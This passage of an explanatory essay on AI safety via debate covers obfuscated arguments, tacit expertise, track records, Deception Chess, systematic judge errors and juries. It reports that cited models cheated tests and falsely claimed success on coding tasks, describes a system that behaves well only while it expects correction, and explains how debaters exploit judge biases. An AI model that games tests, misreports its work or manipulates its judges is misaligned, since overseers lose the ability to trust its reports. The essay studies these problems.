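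A debater can sometimes make an argument more stable by adding other routes to the same conclusion. For the ice cube, the routes are the account based on displacement, Epstein's story of the bubble moving to the top and popping, and the result of melting such a cube in a glass. Suppose the judge accepts the answer if two of the three hold up. This argument has $\rho = 1.5$, so if each route has a 10% chance of failing, the conclusion has at most a 15% chance of failing, however the failures are connected. For a chain of three steps, each with the same 10% chance, it could be 30%. But one wrong intuition can undermine several routes at once. A judge who thinks a bigger cube must push aside more water will think the first two routes are much more than 10% likely to fail.

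*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* raises the hope that questions divide neatly into mathematical ones, where the answer depends on every step, and scientific ones, where there is plenty of noisy evidence. Debaters could then prove the mathematical parts in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, and debate the rest. A Lean proof would have settled the Monty Hall problem. It would also have confirmed Chandrasekhar's algebra, but it would not have settled his dispute with Eddington, which was about the physics.

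The formal guarantee allows few exceptions. Alice will be wrong on fewer than a fraction $5\epsilon$ of questions if at most a fraction $\epsilon/\rho^{d+1}$ lack a stable argument and at most the same fraction contain subclaims she can't answer. With $\rho = 4$ and $d = 3$, guaranteeing an error rate below 10% requires that at most one question in 12,800 lack a stable argument. Training could produce fewer errors than the proof guarantees. But even if surprising truths with fragile arguments are rare, they can exceed this limit, and then the guarantee doesn't apply.

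### Two theoretical results from 2026

The protocol by Li and colleagues, which makes Alice lose if her argument is too sensitive to single errors, works for the same class of problems and is simpler. Bob works out from the structure of the argument how often each claim should be checked, then picks one at random with those odds, so he doesn't need to know which claims are wrong. If Alice's answer is false, she loses a $d$-round debate with probability at least $1/\rho^d$, so repeating the debate often enough will almost certainly catch her. If her answer is true and she has a stable argument, she can always win. Honesty is therefore each side's best policy on every individual question, whatever the other side does.

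Li and colleagues also prove that no rules can do much better if they treat human judgement as a black box, which can answer questions but whose workings can't be examined. To be right 90% of the time, the judge and an honest opponent must between them settle at least $0.8\,\rho^d$ final questions. For a chain of about a million steps, which takes 20 halvings, that is about 840,000 questions. Li and colleagues suggest that rules might avoid this limit by using Bob's ability to solve the same problems as Alice, or by modelling human judgement in some other way.

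All of this assumes the judge always answers the final questions correctly. Suppose instead that the judge is wrong 1% of the time. Checking every step of a 30-step argument will nearly always expose a single flaw, but will also make the judge reject a sound argument 26% of the time. With the 99 papers, checking nine of the 66 would catch a false majority about 94% of the time and reject a true one about 9% of the time. So stability also helps an honest debater whose judge makes occasional mistakes.

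Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Debate is efficient with your time*, reach a much more cheerful figure by counting only what the judge has to read. As in the simplest version of doubly-efficient debate, the judge checks only the step that Bob disputes. If the computation consists of $s$ simple logical operations, the judge needs to read at most

$$\log_2 s + 3$$

bits: enough to identify the operation, plus its two inputs and its output. The paper proves that the problems a judge can settle by reading a number of bits proportional to $\log n$, where $n$ is the size of the input, are exactly the ones that debate can settle efficiently at all. For an input of a million bits, about 20 are enough.

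This doesn't contradict the figure of 840,000, because *Debate is efficient with your time* assumes debaters with unlimited computing power and lists debaters with realistic limits as an open problem. In the factoring debate, the judge could easily read a message naming the false claim, but Bob can't write one. Together, the two results suggest that a long argument is hard to judge because the honest debater has to search for the flaw.

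### How reassuring is prover-estimator debate?

Brown-Cohen and Irving (2025) presented the method in *Prover-Estimator Debate* on the AI Alignment Forum, a discussion site for researchers. In a reply there, Barnes admired the mathematics but didn't think it should much change anyone's view of whether obfuscated arguments are a problem. She also called the paper's title "a bit misleading".

Jacob Pfau, who also works on debate, asked why. He suggested that she might already have seen obfuscation as a threat only to true answers, or might doubt that Bob could find his winning strategy in practice. Barnes replied that she had always seen obfuscation as a problem of telling honest arguments from dishonest ones. A judge could already avoid being fooled by ignoring every argument that might be obfuscated. She thought the new method still didn't solve the examples in her original post.

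Irved agreed with much of this, and he and Brown-Cohen write in their post that the paper doesn't settle whether most questions have stable arguments. The main disagreement is about how valuable a method is if it fails by rejecting truths rather than by accepting falsehoods. Such a method is quite valuable for safety, but much less so for a debater defending a surprising truth, who would still lose.

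Barnes saw two reasons the problem might be smaller than it looks. Obfuscated arguments may be hard to construct for most false claims, and the honest debaters in her experiments may have chosen poor tactics when they could have relied more on independent lines of evidence. She wanted new experiments that used well-trained judges and required very high accuracy, not just an improvement over a baseline. Irving thought later studies had been too weak to detect the problem.

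Pfau proposed testing how often stable arguments exist by asking debaters whether a textbook uses one theorem to prove another. The debaters would see the textbook's proof but the judge wouldn't, so the dishonest debater could offer a different correct proof. The honest debater would then have to argue about which proof is more natural, and Pfau wasn't sure what independent evidence for that would look like.

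## Decisive steps that rest on expert intuition

Deciding which of two correct proofs is more natural takes mathematical taste, and a mathematician with excellent taste may be unable to say what it consists of. If a debate narrows to a step that depends on this kind of judgment, the honest debater can be right about it but have no argument to give the judge.

Barnes and Christiano work from the hypothesis that there are broadly two ways to know things. One is to reason step by step, as in logic or a calculation. The other is to generalise from many examples. Debate is good at checking step-by-step reasoning, but experts often rely on both. Someone who has solved hundreds of physics problems may see at once that the bubble in the ice cube is a distraction, and only afterwards work out the argument about displacement.

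Barnes and Christiano think experts are often justified in being 90% confident of an answer even when they couldn't, in a reasonable time, write an argument that justifies that confidence to a layperson who checks every step. Experts have concepts that make their reasoning much shorter, and they may trust those concepts from long experience without ever having derived them from anything simpler. An honest debater may therefore have to defend a conclusion with an argument unlike the reasoning that led to it.

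The same difficulty limits what an expert can do about an obfuscated argument. A physicist may sense that the argument approaches the problem in a suspicious way. A commenter under Barnes and Christiano's post imagines the physicist having to tell the judge that, after doing a lot of physics problems, they find this approach messy and another one cleaner. The judge hasn't done those problems, and the dishonest debater can make the same complaint about the honest argument.

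Tacit expertise is reliable judgement that its holder can't fully explain in reasons others can check. A debater who has it may deserve to win, but the judge needs a way to tell it from a bluff.

### A toy spring on video

Barnes and colleagues met a simple version of this problem in 2019, when they tried a question about the counterintuitive behaviour of slinkies. Videos showed clearly what happens, but neither the debaters nor the experimenters could easily find a compelling explanation, and it seemed to the team that nobody understood why it happens. They decided to avoid such questions, and wrote that they neither expect nor require debate to work when a debater has evidence that something happens but doesn't know why.

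That is a sensible way to choose test questions, but it excludes much of what experts know. The slinky is also an unusually easy case, because an honest debater can play the video if allowed. A doctor may rely on twenty years of seeing patients, but can't show the judge all that experience. An AI system may have learned from billions of examples, and the judge would have to go through them and draw the same lesson.

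### What people can't say and what they haven't said

Michael Polanyi, a chemist who became a philosopher, wrote in *The Tacit Dimension* (1966) that "we can know more than we can tell". Most people can pick out a friend's face in a crowd but can't explain how. Polanyi called this tacit knowledge.

For a debater, it matters why the knowledge is tacit. The sociologist Harry Collins, in *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge* (2010), distinguishes knowledge people haven't put into words from knowledge they can't. In the early 1970s he studied laboratories trying to build a new kind of laser. He found none that had succeeded from written instructions alone, and the successful ones had all been in contact with people who had a working laser. Some of what they learned, such as how short a certain wire had to be, could have gone into an article if the builders had realised that it mattered.

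Other knowledge is harder to pass on in words. Physicists can describe how a bicycle stays upright, but nobody learns to ride from the description. Riding in city traffic also takes a sense of what other people will do, which Collins thinks a person can get only by living among them.

When an expert's knowledge is merely unstated, an honest debater may be able to put it into words the judge can use. *Sexing Day-Old Chicks* (Biederman and Shiffrar, 1987) reports an example from sorting newly hatched chicks by sex, a skill that experts are often said to be unable to explain. One short instruction about where to look and what shape to look for raised beginners' accuracy on 18 photographs from about 60% to 84%, which was comparable to the professionals' accuracy on the same pictures. Sorting live chicks at speed takes far more practice, but a debate judge wouldn't need to do that. So it is worth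 having the debater search hard for a cue the judge can see before treating a disputed step as beyond argument.

An AI system may have learned patterns that there are no words for. If so, the judge has to decide whether to trust the system's intuition without an explanation.

### When an intuition deserves trust

Daniel Kahneman spent much of his career documenting errors of judgement. Gary Klein studied firefighters and other professionals whose snap decisions often turn out well. They worked together for several years to find out where they disagreed, and reported in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009) that they mostly agreed, including on two conditions for trusting an intuition.

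1. The environment is regular, so that the signs an expert can notice have a stable connection with what happens next.
2. The expert has had enough practice, with good feedback, to learn those connections.

If either condition fails, an intuition may still be right, but only by luck. Kahneman and Klein warn that an expert's confidence is a poor guide, since people can feel just as sure of an intuition they had no chance to learn. A judge can investigate both conditions without understanding the intuition itself, for example by finding out whether a doctor has seen many similar patients and learned what happened to them.

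Chess meets both conditions easily. The rules never change, every game has a result, and a strong player has seen tens of thousands of patterns. If a judge still doubts a strong player's feeling about a move, the debaters can often play on, as in the Go example.

Expert intuition has a mixed record in medicine. Kahneman and Klein describe nurses who could tell that a premature baby was developing a dangerous infection before blood tests showed it. At first the nurses couldn't say how. When questioned carefully about particular babies, they described a range of signs, some missing from the medical literature and a few the opposite of the signs of infection in adults. A judge who knew only about adults would have found those opposite signs implausible, although the nurses were right.

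Other doctors get much worse feedback. In *Thinking, Fast and Slow* (2011), Kahneman contrasts anaesthetists, who quickly see the effects of what they do, with radiologists, who learn little about the diseases they miss. Kahneman and Klein also retell the story of an early twentieth-century physician who seemed able to predict which patients on his ward would develop typhoid. He checked his hunches by feeling patients' tongues without washing his hands in between, so he was giving them the disease. In a debate, his record would have looked like excellent evidence of his skill.

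Expert intuition is least reliable for choosing research problems. It can take years to see whether a problem was worth working on, and by then luck and the skill of the people involved have affected the result. Researchers also rarely learn what the problems they turned down would have led to. They get much quicker feedback on smaller matters, such as whether an experiment will run properly, so an experienced researcher's intuition may be excellent on those but close to worthless on the direction of a whole field.

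### Debating the record

If an expert can't explain a hunch, the debaters can argue about how often similar hunches have been right. This replaces a question the judge can't answer with one that mostly involves counting, but it is easy to count the wrong thing.

Suppose a doctor's hunch and a textbook rule have each given a yes-or-no answer in 100 past cases whose outcomes everyone now knows. The hunch was right in 85 cases and the rule in 60. They disagree about today's case, and the judge finds the rule's answer much more plausible.

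The judge needs to know how often the hunch was right when it conflicted with the rule. Comparing 85 with 60 doesn't show this, because those totals include all the cases in which the two agreed, and there would have been nothing to debate in those.

Say they disagreed in 35 cases. Exactly one of them was right each time, because the answer had to be yes or no. In the other 65 they were right or wrong together, so the hunch's whole lead of 25 comes from the disagreements. If the hunch was right in $a$ of them, then

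$$a - (35 - a) = 25,$$

which gives $a = 30$.

| | Cases | Hunch right | Rule right |
|---|---|---|---|
| They agreed | 65 | 55 | 55 |
| They disagreed | 35 | 30 | 5 |
| Total | 100 | 85 | 60 |

The hunch was right in 30 of the 35 disagreements, or 86%. That this is so close to the overall 85% is a coincidence. With $D$ disagreements and the same totals, the share is

$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{25}{2D}.$$

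$D$ could be any odd number from 25 to 55 (an even number would give fractional counts), so the hunch might have been right in every disagreement or in as few as 73% of them. A debater who quotes only the totals leaves out $D$, which is needed to judge how reliable the hunch was, so the opponent should ask for it.

The judge can also misuse the 86% by counting the textbook rule twice. Suppose they gave the doctor's answer a 10% chance only because the rule pointed the other way. If they then multiplied their odds of 1 to 9 by the hunch's record of 6 to 1, they would get only 40% and rule for the textbook. But the rule disagreed with the hunch in all 35 cases, so the 86% already takes that disagreement into account. Unless the judge has some other reason for doubt, they should give the hunch about an 86% chance of being right. With only 35 cases, though, the true figure could easily be anywhere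 from about 71% to 94%.

### Where a record stops helping

A track record requires known outcomes, but AI debate is meant for questions whose answers people can't check, so the available record will usually come from easier questions. Feedback may also cover only some of the cases. If a hospital runs a definitive test only on patients the doctor suspects are ill, the ill patients the doctor overlooked are not counted.

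The case may also be unlike any in the expert's track record. Eddington had excellent intuitions about ordinary stars, and someone in 1935 could have listed many times he had been right. That list would not have shown whether he was right about matter compressed far beyond anything he had been able to observe.

The debaters may also disagree about which past cases count. Suppose that 28 of the 35 disagreements concerned adults, and the hunch was right in 27 of them. The other seven concerned children, as today's case does, and the hunch was right in three. The hunch was right 86% of the time if all 35 cases count, but only 43% of the time if just the children count, in which case the judge should lean slightly towards the textbook.

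Either choice could be reasonable, because seven cases are very little evidence but children may really differ from adults. The doctor may feel that this child's illness behaves like the adult cases, and that feeling can be as hard to explain as the original hunch. The debate then depends on the kind of judgement it was supposed to avoid. Fixing the groups before anyone knows what the dispute will be would at least stop the debaters from choosing whichever comparison suits them.

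Unlike human experts, the two debaters in AI debate are usually copies of the same system. They therefore have the same track record, and each can claim that the system's trained intuition favours its answer. Organisers would have to find out which answer the system favoured before it had a side to defend. Even then, if the system expected a debate, its answer might be influenced by which one was likely to win.

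### Deception Chess

*Deception Chess* (Zane, 2023) tested what happens when a person has to use advice from experts who may be lying, in a game organised through LessWrong, a discussion site popular with AI safety researchers. A weak player, Alex, faced a chess program with the help of three stronger players. One adviser, Zane, wanted Alex to win, while the other two secretly wanted him to lose.

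Zane estimated Alex's strength at very roughly 800 to 900 on the US Chess Federation rating scale and the advisers' at up to 1600. With a gap that large, the stronger player should win almost every time. The program was probably at 1200 to 1300. The four of them discussed the moves online for about two and a half hours.

Alex won. He also finished the game 70% sure that one of the liars was the honest adviser.

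That liar gave mostly sound advice to build up a good record and betray Alex later, but the program played so badly that the game ended before he had much of a chance. At one point, Zane, the honest adviser, recommended a queen move that the liar also privately thought was best. The liar invented a worry that the queen might get trapped, and Alex made a safer move. A chess engine later showed that the worry was correct, so the lie had probably saved Alex from a serious blunder. Near the end, Zane recommended a pawn move that would have led to a simple win, but it looked like a sacrifice, so everyone distrusted it and Alex played a more ordinary move.

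Alex said he had concentrated on judging the moves rather than the advisers. He found it much easier to recognise a good move than to think of one, and he avoided positions that looked risky even when the advice in favour was strong. This worked well enough here, but the same caution would lose the game in a position where only a strange-looking move can save it.

A second game went worse. The player was new to chess, and his three advisers were much stronger, rated around 1900 on a website where ratings run higher. Because he couldn't follow more than a move or two ahead, they had to argue about general principles, and the honest adviser found it harder to justify his suggestions than the liars did. Short of time, the player ignored the honest adviser's protests, followed a liar's advice to capture a rook, and lost his queen. Afterwards he was sure the adviser who suggested the capture had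 been lying, and he correctly identified the other liar once he learned there were two.

The player who won trusted a liar most, while the player who lost could name both liars. Working out whom to trust and making good decisions seem to be fairly separate skills, but Zane only ever organised two games, so the evidence is weak. Zane found the first game somewhat encouraging but doubted that its result would hold with a larger gap in skill. He added that a single successful lie might be enough in a situation with real stakes.

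### Learning the prior

Barnes and Christiano suggest that where debate can't verify an AI system's judgement in each case, people may need some other reason to trust what the system has learned. Christiano had proposed one in *Learning the prior* (2020), which concerns how a system generalises from its training examples to cases it hasn't seen.

Suppose a neural network learns to detect pneumonia in chest X-rays, and most of the sick patients in its training data come from one hospital. It may learn to recognise that hospital's images instead of signs of pneumonia. It will then do very well on the training data but fail when another hospital uses it. A person who could see what the network had learned would object immediately, but that information is spread over millions of numbers inside it.

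Christiano's idea is to have the computer search for lessons in a form that people can use. In outline, it works like this.

1. The computer proposes a set of notes $Z$, such as facts about the lungs and rules for reading X-rays.
2. People judge how plausible the notes are, before considering the training data.
3. People use the notes to predict the answers in the training data.
4. The computer looks for the notes that do best on plausibility and prediction together.
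5. People use the winning notes to make predictions about new cases.

Nobody could do this by hand for millions of examples, so AI models learn to imitate the people's judgements. If $x_i$ is an X-ray, $y_i$ is the correct diagnosis and $P_H$ stands for a probability given by a person, the search maximises

$$\log P_H(Z) + \sum_i \log P_H(y_i \mid x_i, Z).$$

The expression is Bayes' rule in logarithms. A note saying "this hospital's patients have pneumonia" might fit the training data as well as one about cloudy patches in the lungs. But a doctor would find the hospital note much less plausible as a general rule for diagnosing pneumonia, so the note about cloudy patches would score higher.

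Because people's sense of what is plausible is built into the search, a surprising truth still starts at a disadvantage, though enough data can overcome it. Suppose people think a surprising set of notes is 1,000 times less plausible than a familiar one, but it makes the correct diagnosis 10% more probable in each of 100 independent cases. The evidence then favours the surprising set by a factor of $1.1^{100}$, or nearly 14,000, so it wins by about 14 to 1. But if the two sets fit the training data equally well and differ only on new cases, the search favours the familiar set even when the surprising one is correct.

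*Notes on Learning the Prior* treats the proposal as an instructive exercise rather than a complete plan, and identifies how to represent the notes as the central issue. Notes short enough to read will leave out much of what a capable network has learned. If the notes are too long to read, people will need help judging them, which Christiano suggests getting from methods such as debate. Those methods would run into the same problem wherever the notes contained something that nobody could explain.

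Safety is another reason to want to know how a system generalises. *Notes on Learning the Prior* describes the worry that a system might predict well as long as it expects someone to correct it, and stop once it predicts that nobody can. Such a system could have a perfect record on questions with known answers, but that record wouldn't show how well it answers the questions people wanted its help with.

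### Research tasks without clear criteria

Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), including Pfau and Irving, argue in *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* that these problems could make safety research done by AI systems dangerously misleading. The paper, from the UK's AI Security Institute, considers a plan in which AI systems gradually take over safety research, including the assessment of whether the next, more capable system is safe to release. Bowkis and colleagues think such an assessment could be convincing and badly wrong even if none of the AI systems doing the research is trying to deceive anyone.

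The argument begins with "fuzzy" tasks, which lack clear criteria for success. Some are easy to supervise. For example, people can't easily define a bus, but they know one when they see it. Others are hard to supervise because human judgement about them is systematically flawed. Examples include deciding what an experiment on a small, safe model shows about a much more powerful one, and deciding which lines of research deserve support.

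Human scientists also misjudge such things. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed that light travelled through a substance called the aether, and they gave up the idea only after later experiments and Einstein's theory of relativity. Bowkis and colleagues argue that safety research can't count on such correction, because a mistake might be discovered only after someone has released a dangerous system. In Kahneman and Klein's terms, nobody gets the practice with feedback that would make their intuition trustworthy.

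Combining the evidence also takes judgement. Suppose ten papers each suggest that a system is safe, and each has a 20% chance of being misleading. If these chances are independent, the probability that all ten mislead is about one in ten million. But if all ten rely on the same assumption, which has a 5% chance of being false, and all would mislead if it were false, the probability is at least 5%. Each paper might be faultless given the assumption, so someone has to notice that they share it. Bowkis and colleagues point out that a large body of AI research may share assumptions nobody has noticed.

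They expect mistakes by AI systems doing research to be harder to find than those of human researchers. Training on human approval removes only the errors that reviewers catch. The systems may also make mistakes that no person would think to look for, or rely on patterns, learned from huge amounts of data, that people can't evaluate.

The figures the paper cites from current models support only part of this. On coding tasks that were impossible to complete, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time, and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed success in 29% of samples. Capable systems therefore sometimes produce work that only looks right, but people detected it in these cases, and the paper accepts that many such errors are still relatively easy to catch. Its case for undetected errors is mainly an argument about where training leads.

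Debate could help by splitting a fuzzy question into smaller ones, though Bowkis and colleagues expect some of those to be fuzzy too. After several rounds, the remaining question might be how relevant one experiment is to the safety of a different system. Good researchers could disagree about that and have nothing simpler left to check. Bowkis and colleagues think splitting is still useful if the pieces are easier to judge than the whole, but they consider how often this happens an open question. One way to find out would be to measure how much a method such as debate helps non-specialists with tasks that only specialists can judge unaided.

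### Refusing answers that nobody can explain

A judge could avoid all this by refusing any answer that comes without a checkable explanation. Christiano describes the drawback in an 80,000 Hours podcast interview, *Paul Christiano on how OpenAI is developing real solutions*. In his example, an AI system recommends a design for a particle accelerator and gives an inscrutable argument about physics. People can approve the design and see whether the results are good, or they can refuse because they don't understand it. If they always refuse, they permanently give up a large range of things the system could do for them.

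The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin thinks people often overestimate how much is lost by refusing unexplained answers. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions and Use Interpretable Models Instead* (2019), she argues that important decisions should rest on models that people can follow from the start. One of her examples is a secret commercial formula for predicting which defendants will be arrested again. A few simple rules, based mainly on age and past offences, were about as accurate, so almost nothing would be lost by refusing the formula's unexplained answer.

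Medicine provides the main counterexamples. The philosopher Alex John London points out in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019) that doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it worked. Patients needed good evidence that it worked. If doctors had insisted on a mechanism, as many of Wegener's critics did, their patients would have gone without the drug.

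Rudin and London disagree less about AI debate than this suggests, because aspirin had a record that people could check. Refusing an answer is most reasonable when it has neither an explanation nor a relevant record, especially if acting on it could do great harm. If a wrong decision would do ten times as much damage as a right one would do good, a judge should act only if they are more than 91% sure. Even the doctor's hunch, with its 86% record, doesn't meet that threshold.

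A judge can decline to act on an answer without ruling against it. If the debater who doesn't explain their answer always loses, training will reward debaters for attaching an explanation to everything, including answers they reached in some other way, and a false answer with a neat explanation will beat a true answer with none. The judge could instead declare no winner, so that neither debater gains. This removes the reward for invented explanations only if the judge can recognise them, and the honest debater still gets no reward for being right.

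## Judges who are reliably wrong on the final question

A debate can also narrow to a question that every judge feels able to answer and most get wrong. Suppose the last round of the ice cube debate is about whether a bigger floating cube must push aside more water. The answer is no, but if 60% of people say yes, the honest debater will usually lose, even though the debate narrowed as planned.

Asking more judges makes this worse. The table shows how often a majority vote is right if judges make their mistakes independently.

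| Number of judges | Each judge is right 60% of the time | Each judge is right 40% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 40% |
| 11 | 75% | 25% |
| 101 | 98% | 2% |

A large vote cancels out most individual mistakes when each judge is right 60% of the time, because the judges go wrong for different reasons. If each judge is right only 40% of the time, they share a systematic judge error, a mistake they make consistently on a kind of question, and adding more votes only makes the wrong verdict more certain.

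The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) draws the same distinction in *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* (2025). A procedure that consults people can correct for random errors by asking enough times, but it has to ask different questions to get around systematic ones.

### Letting the challenger overrule the judge

*Dodging systematic human errors* starts from a debate that would be safe if people made only random errors. It then assumes that people are wrong on at most a small fraction $\varepsilon$ of questions, but that nobody knows which ones.

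Alice argues that a claim is true, and Bob tries to show that it is false. Bob gets a new power. He picks a set of questions to reject, and whenever the debate puts one of them to people, he can replace their answer with any answer he likes. If $R(x) = 1$ marks the questions he rejects, his power has the limit

$$\Pr_{x\sim\mu}\big[R(x)=1\big] \le \varepsilon,$$

where the distribution $\mu$ describes how often each question $x$ comes up. A claim counts as proven only if Alice can defend it whatever set Bob picks.

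Suppose there are 1,000 equally common questions and $\varepsilon$ is 1%, so Bob can overrule ten answers. If Alice has one argument that depends on three answers, Bob overrules one of the three and she loses, even if her claim is true and people would have answered all three correctly.

Now suppose she has eleven arguments, each sufficient by itself, and no two rely on the same question. Bob can break at most ten, so one survives and the claim counts as proven. The claim must also be true, because eleven arguments for a false claim would need at least eleven wrong answers from people, one for each argument, and the assumption allows only ten.

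If both debaters have unlimited computing power, Alice can win exactly when some argument for her claim survives errors on any $\varepsilon$-fraction of questions. UK AISI is less sure what happens with realistic debaters. Bob could then reject only sets of questions he can describe efficiently, and people's actual mistakes may not form such a set.

### A saved copy of Bob

Bob could abuse this power by claiming that any question whose answer hurt him had already been in his set. He can't write the set down beforehand, because it would have to cover every question the debate might reach. UK AISI's solution borrows from cross-examination.

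1. Organisers show the debaters the question and save a copy of Bob, called Cliff.
2. They ask Cliff about a random sample of questions drawn from $\mu$, to check that he doesn't reject too many.
3. Alice and Bob debate. Whenever the debate puts a question to people, the organisers ask Cliff whether to reject it.
4. If he says yes, Bob supplies the answer.
5. The organisers reset Cliff after every question, so he can't adjust his answers to how the debate is going.

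If $\varepsilon$ is 1%, Cliff should reject at most about 100 of 10,000 sampled answers. Alice and Bob can both predict which ones he will reject, so Alice can avoid relying on them.

Cliff has to work out a great deal before he knows where the debate will go. UK AISI considered building him up gradually as the debate narrows, but found no way to do it. Different parts of an argument can depend on the same question, so organisers can't simply give each part its own share of the rejections.

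### Ordinary questions and the ones debaters steer towards

The limit on Bob also depends on whether the organisers count the questions people normally meet or the final questions that debates reach once the debaters have learned to play well. UK AISI stresses that these two sets of questions can be very different.

Suppose judges are wrong on 1% of ordinary questions. If trained debaters steer half of all debates to a final question inside that 1%, the judges' accuracy falls from 99% to 50%. They are no worse at answering any given question, but the questions they get wrong have become 50 times as common.

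Bob's power to overrule the judges could help, depending on how the organisers set the limit.

| Bob may overrule | Mistakes he can correct | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| 1% of ordinary questions | All of them | He can also dictate the final answer in half of all debates |
| 1% of final questions | One in 50 | 49% of debates still end in a mistake |
| 50% of final questions | All of them | He can overrule half of everything the judges decide |

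The limit based on ordinary questions protects the judges from false claims if Bob finds all their mistakes. But Alice can then prove a true claim only with an argument that avoids those questions, and there may not be one. UK AISI warns that a low error rate on ordinary questions isn't enough to make debate safe.

Organisers may not know how often people meet each kind of question in ordinary life, but they can find out which final questions come up by watching trained debaters. They would have to keep watching, because a change in the rules will change where debates end. A dishonest Alice has no reason to steer towards questions on which Bob can overrule the judge.

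The digit experiment by Irving and colleagues shows this clustering on a small scale. When the judging program saw six random pixels of a handwritten digit, its mistakes were spread across many pairs of digits. In debates, the lies that succeeded were mostly about 8s and 9s, such as passing off a 5 as an 8 or a 4 as a 9. Irving and colleagues think this probably happened because debaters could reveal only the digit's white pixels. Otherwise, an honest debater could have disproved an 8 by revealing a black pixel where an 8 would be white. A better rule might have removed this weakness, but someone first had to know the right answers and notice where the lies clustered.

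### Two objections

A commenter on UK AISI's post asked how an experiment could measure $\varepsilon$ when many of the questions have no known answer to check people's answers against.

One of the two options in the author's reply is to spend more on a sample of questions, for example by giving teams of experts more time, and count how often their answers differ from those of ordinary judges. If they differ on 5 of 500 questions, the estimated error rate is about 1%, with a range of roughly 0.3% to 2.3%. This works only if the organisers know which distribution to sample from, and it misses any mistake that the experts and ordinary judges both make.

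The other option is to raise $\varepsilon$ until the system stops making useful progress on its task, and then lower it a little. The author conceded that this "isn't amazing". It gives the organisers the most protection they can get while the system is still useful, which may be less than they need. If useful work stops at an $\varepsilon$ of 1% and people are wrong on 3% of questions, the guarantee doesn't apply.

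The reader also worried that a true claim might depend on a tiny set of answers. Suppose the human judges were replaced with a halting oracle, a hypothetical device that can always determine whether a computer program will eventually stop. Alice says that a particular program will stop, but can't prove it. Almost all the oracle's possible answers are about other programs, so Bob can overrule every answer relevant to this one and stay well within his limit. Alice loses, although her claim is true and the oracle is always right.

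In UK AISI's procedure, Bob picks his set after seeing the question under debate, because the organisers save Cliff after the question has been posed. If Bob had to choose beforehand, he couldn't target one particular claim. But he would then reject the questions that won him the most debates, and these might not be the ones people get wrong.

The ice cube question has the same problem. Questions about floating objects probably make up much less than 1% of what people normally ask, so Bob could overrule every answer about them. Alice could not then prove that the water level stays the same, even to judges who understood displacement perfectly. She could offer other evidence, such as a video of a cube melting in a marked glass, but Bob would have plenty of rejections left for questions about that.

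An unproven claim may still be true. Organisers could run a separate debate for each answer, and if neither "stays the same" nor "falls" survived its debate, the question would remain open.

### Juries with different blind spots

Training rewards whatever wins, so debaters can learn to exploit a judge's error without knowing it. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026) reports that arguments written to exploit known biases moved human verdicts about nine percentage points towards whichever side used them.

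Voudouris, Witte and Akata call this "judge hacking" in *Judge hacking in recursive debate protocols* (2026). According to Carro and colleagues, the three researchers show that systematic judge errors could let dishonest debaters win, and argue on theoretical grounds that diverse juries could reduce the risk.

A jury helps if its members are wrong about different things. Suppose a jury has one member from each of three groups, and each group is systematically wrong on 1% of questions. The majority is wrong only when at least two groups are. If the groups' errors are independent, that happens on about 3 questions in 10,000, compared with 100 for any single judge. If all three groups are wrong on the same questions, the jury is also wrong on 100, and adding more members from those groups doesn't reduce that number.

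The overlap is much smaller, so debaters should find it harder to end a debate there. But if they ended half of all debates there, the jury would again be wrong half the time. Voudouris and colleagues therefore consider it crucial to test juries on the worst claims that debaters could steer them towards. A jury's average accuracy could be excellent despite this weakness.

Choosing people at random won't necessarily produce a diverse jury. If 60% of the population thinks that a bigger floating cube must push aside more water, most random juries will have a majority that thinks so. Organisers would have to look for people who make different mistakes, but they can't observe mistakes on questions whose answers nobody knows. Differences in education or profession might be a rough guide.

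AI judges may be especially poor at correcting each other. In *SLMJury* (2026), the strongest judges shared most of their mistakes, and the best jury of three was only 0.06 percentage points more accurate than the best single judge. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) examined 83 answers that one AI judge had confidently misjudged, and the median verdict of three other AI judges was wrong in the same way on 82 of them.

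Voudouris and colleagues leave open how to weight jurors by confidence, how diverse a jury should be, whether jurors should talk to each other, and whether a jury should mix people with AI systems. Carro and colleagues' experiments bear on all four questions, and their human judges got the best results by voting.

### Selecting and training judges

In 2018, Irving and colleagues suggested taking a majority vote of several randomly chosen judges, which addresses only random errors. They also suggested finding better judges, which is more promising because it can turn a systematic error back into a random one.

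Screening judges can make a majority vote reliable if it raises the share who answer correctly safely above half. Suppose only 30% of people answer a certain kind of question correctly, and a screening test passes 80% of those people and 20% of everyone else. Of all the people who take the test, 24% pass and would answer correctly, while 14% pass and would answer wrongly. About 63% of those who pass are therefore right, and a majority vote among 101 of them will be right more than 99% of the time.

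Such a test is hard to find. Irving and colleagues suggest comparing each judge with a stronger signal, such as the majority vote, or using separate tests. Comparison with the majority would backfire here because it would mark down the 30% who are right. For separate tests, they cite a study in which cognitive ability and open-mindedness partly predicted who was prone to belief bias. In another study, people who could think of alternative versions of an argument's premises showed less of this bias. Neither finding shows that a test could identify the people who are right about floating objects.

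Better instructions might help too. Irving and colleagues cite evidence that people can score higher on science tests when told to answer with what they know rather than what they believe. The studies they cite on whether time pressure affects belief bias have conflicting results.

Training judges can correct the mistakes trainers already know about. A judge who has practised on twenty puzzles about floating objects should be much harder to fool with the twenty-first. But the debaters will keep training too, and they will be rewarded for finding mistakes the course didn't cover. So the error rate measured at the end of the course may soon be out of date.

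### Declining to rule

When organisers know which kinds of question people get wrong, the judge can refuse to rule on those questions, and Bob doesn't need to overrule anyone. In the earlier example, half of all debates ended on such a question. A judge who could recognise these questions would declare no winner in those 5,000 debates and rule correctly in the other 5,000.

Debaters will adapt to this rule too. If a draw is worth half a win, a dishonest debater who is about to lose will steer the debate towards a question on the list. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* suggests letting debaters block listed claims, which avoids rewarding this tactic. But if claims about floating objects are on the list, the honest debater can't use displacement to explain the ice cube.

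For mistakes that nobody has listed, judges could decline to rule when they are unsure. Carro and colleagues tried this on verdicts that human judges had already given, which were 61.3% accurate overall. Keeping only the verdicts with a confidence of at least 75 out of 100 raised accuracy to 74.0%. A threshold of 85 raised it only to 75.0% and left 27.6% of the verdicts.

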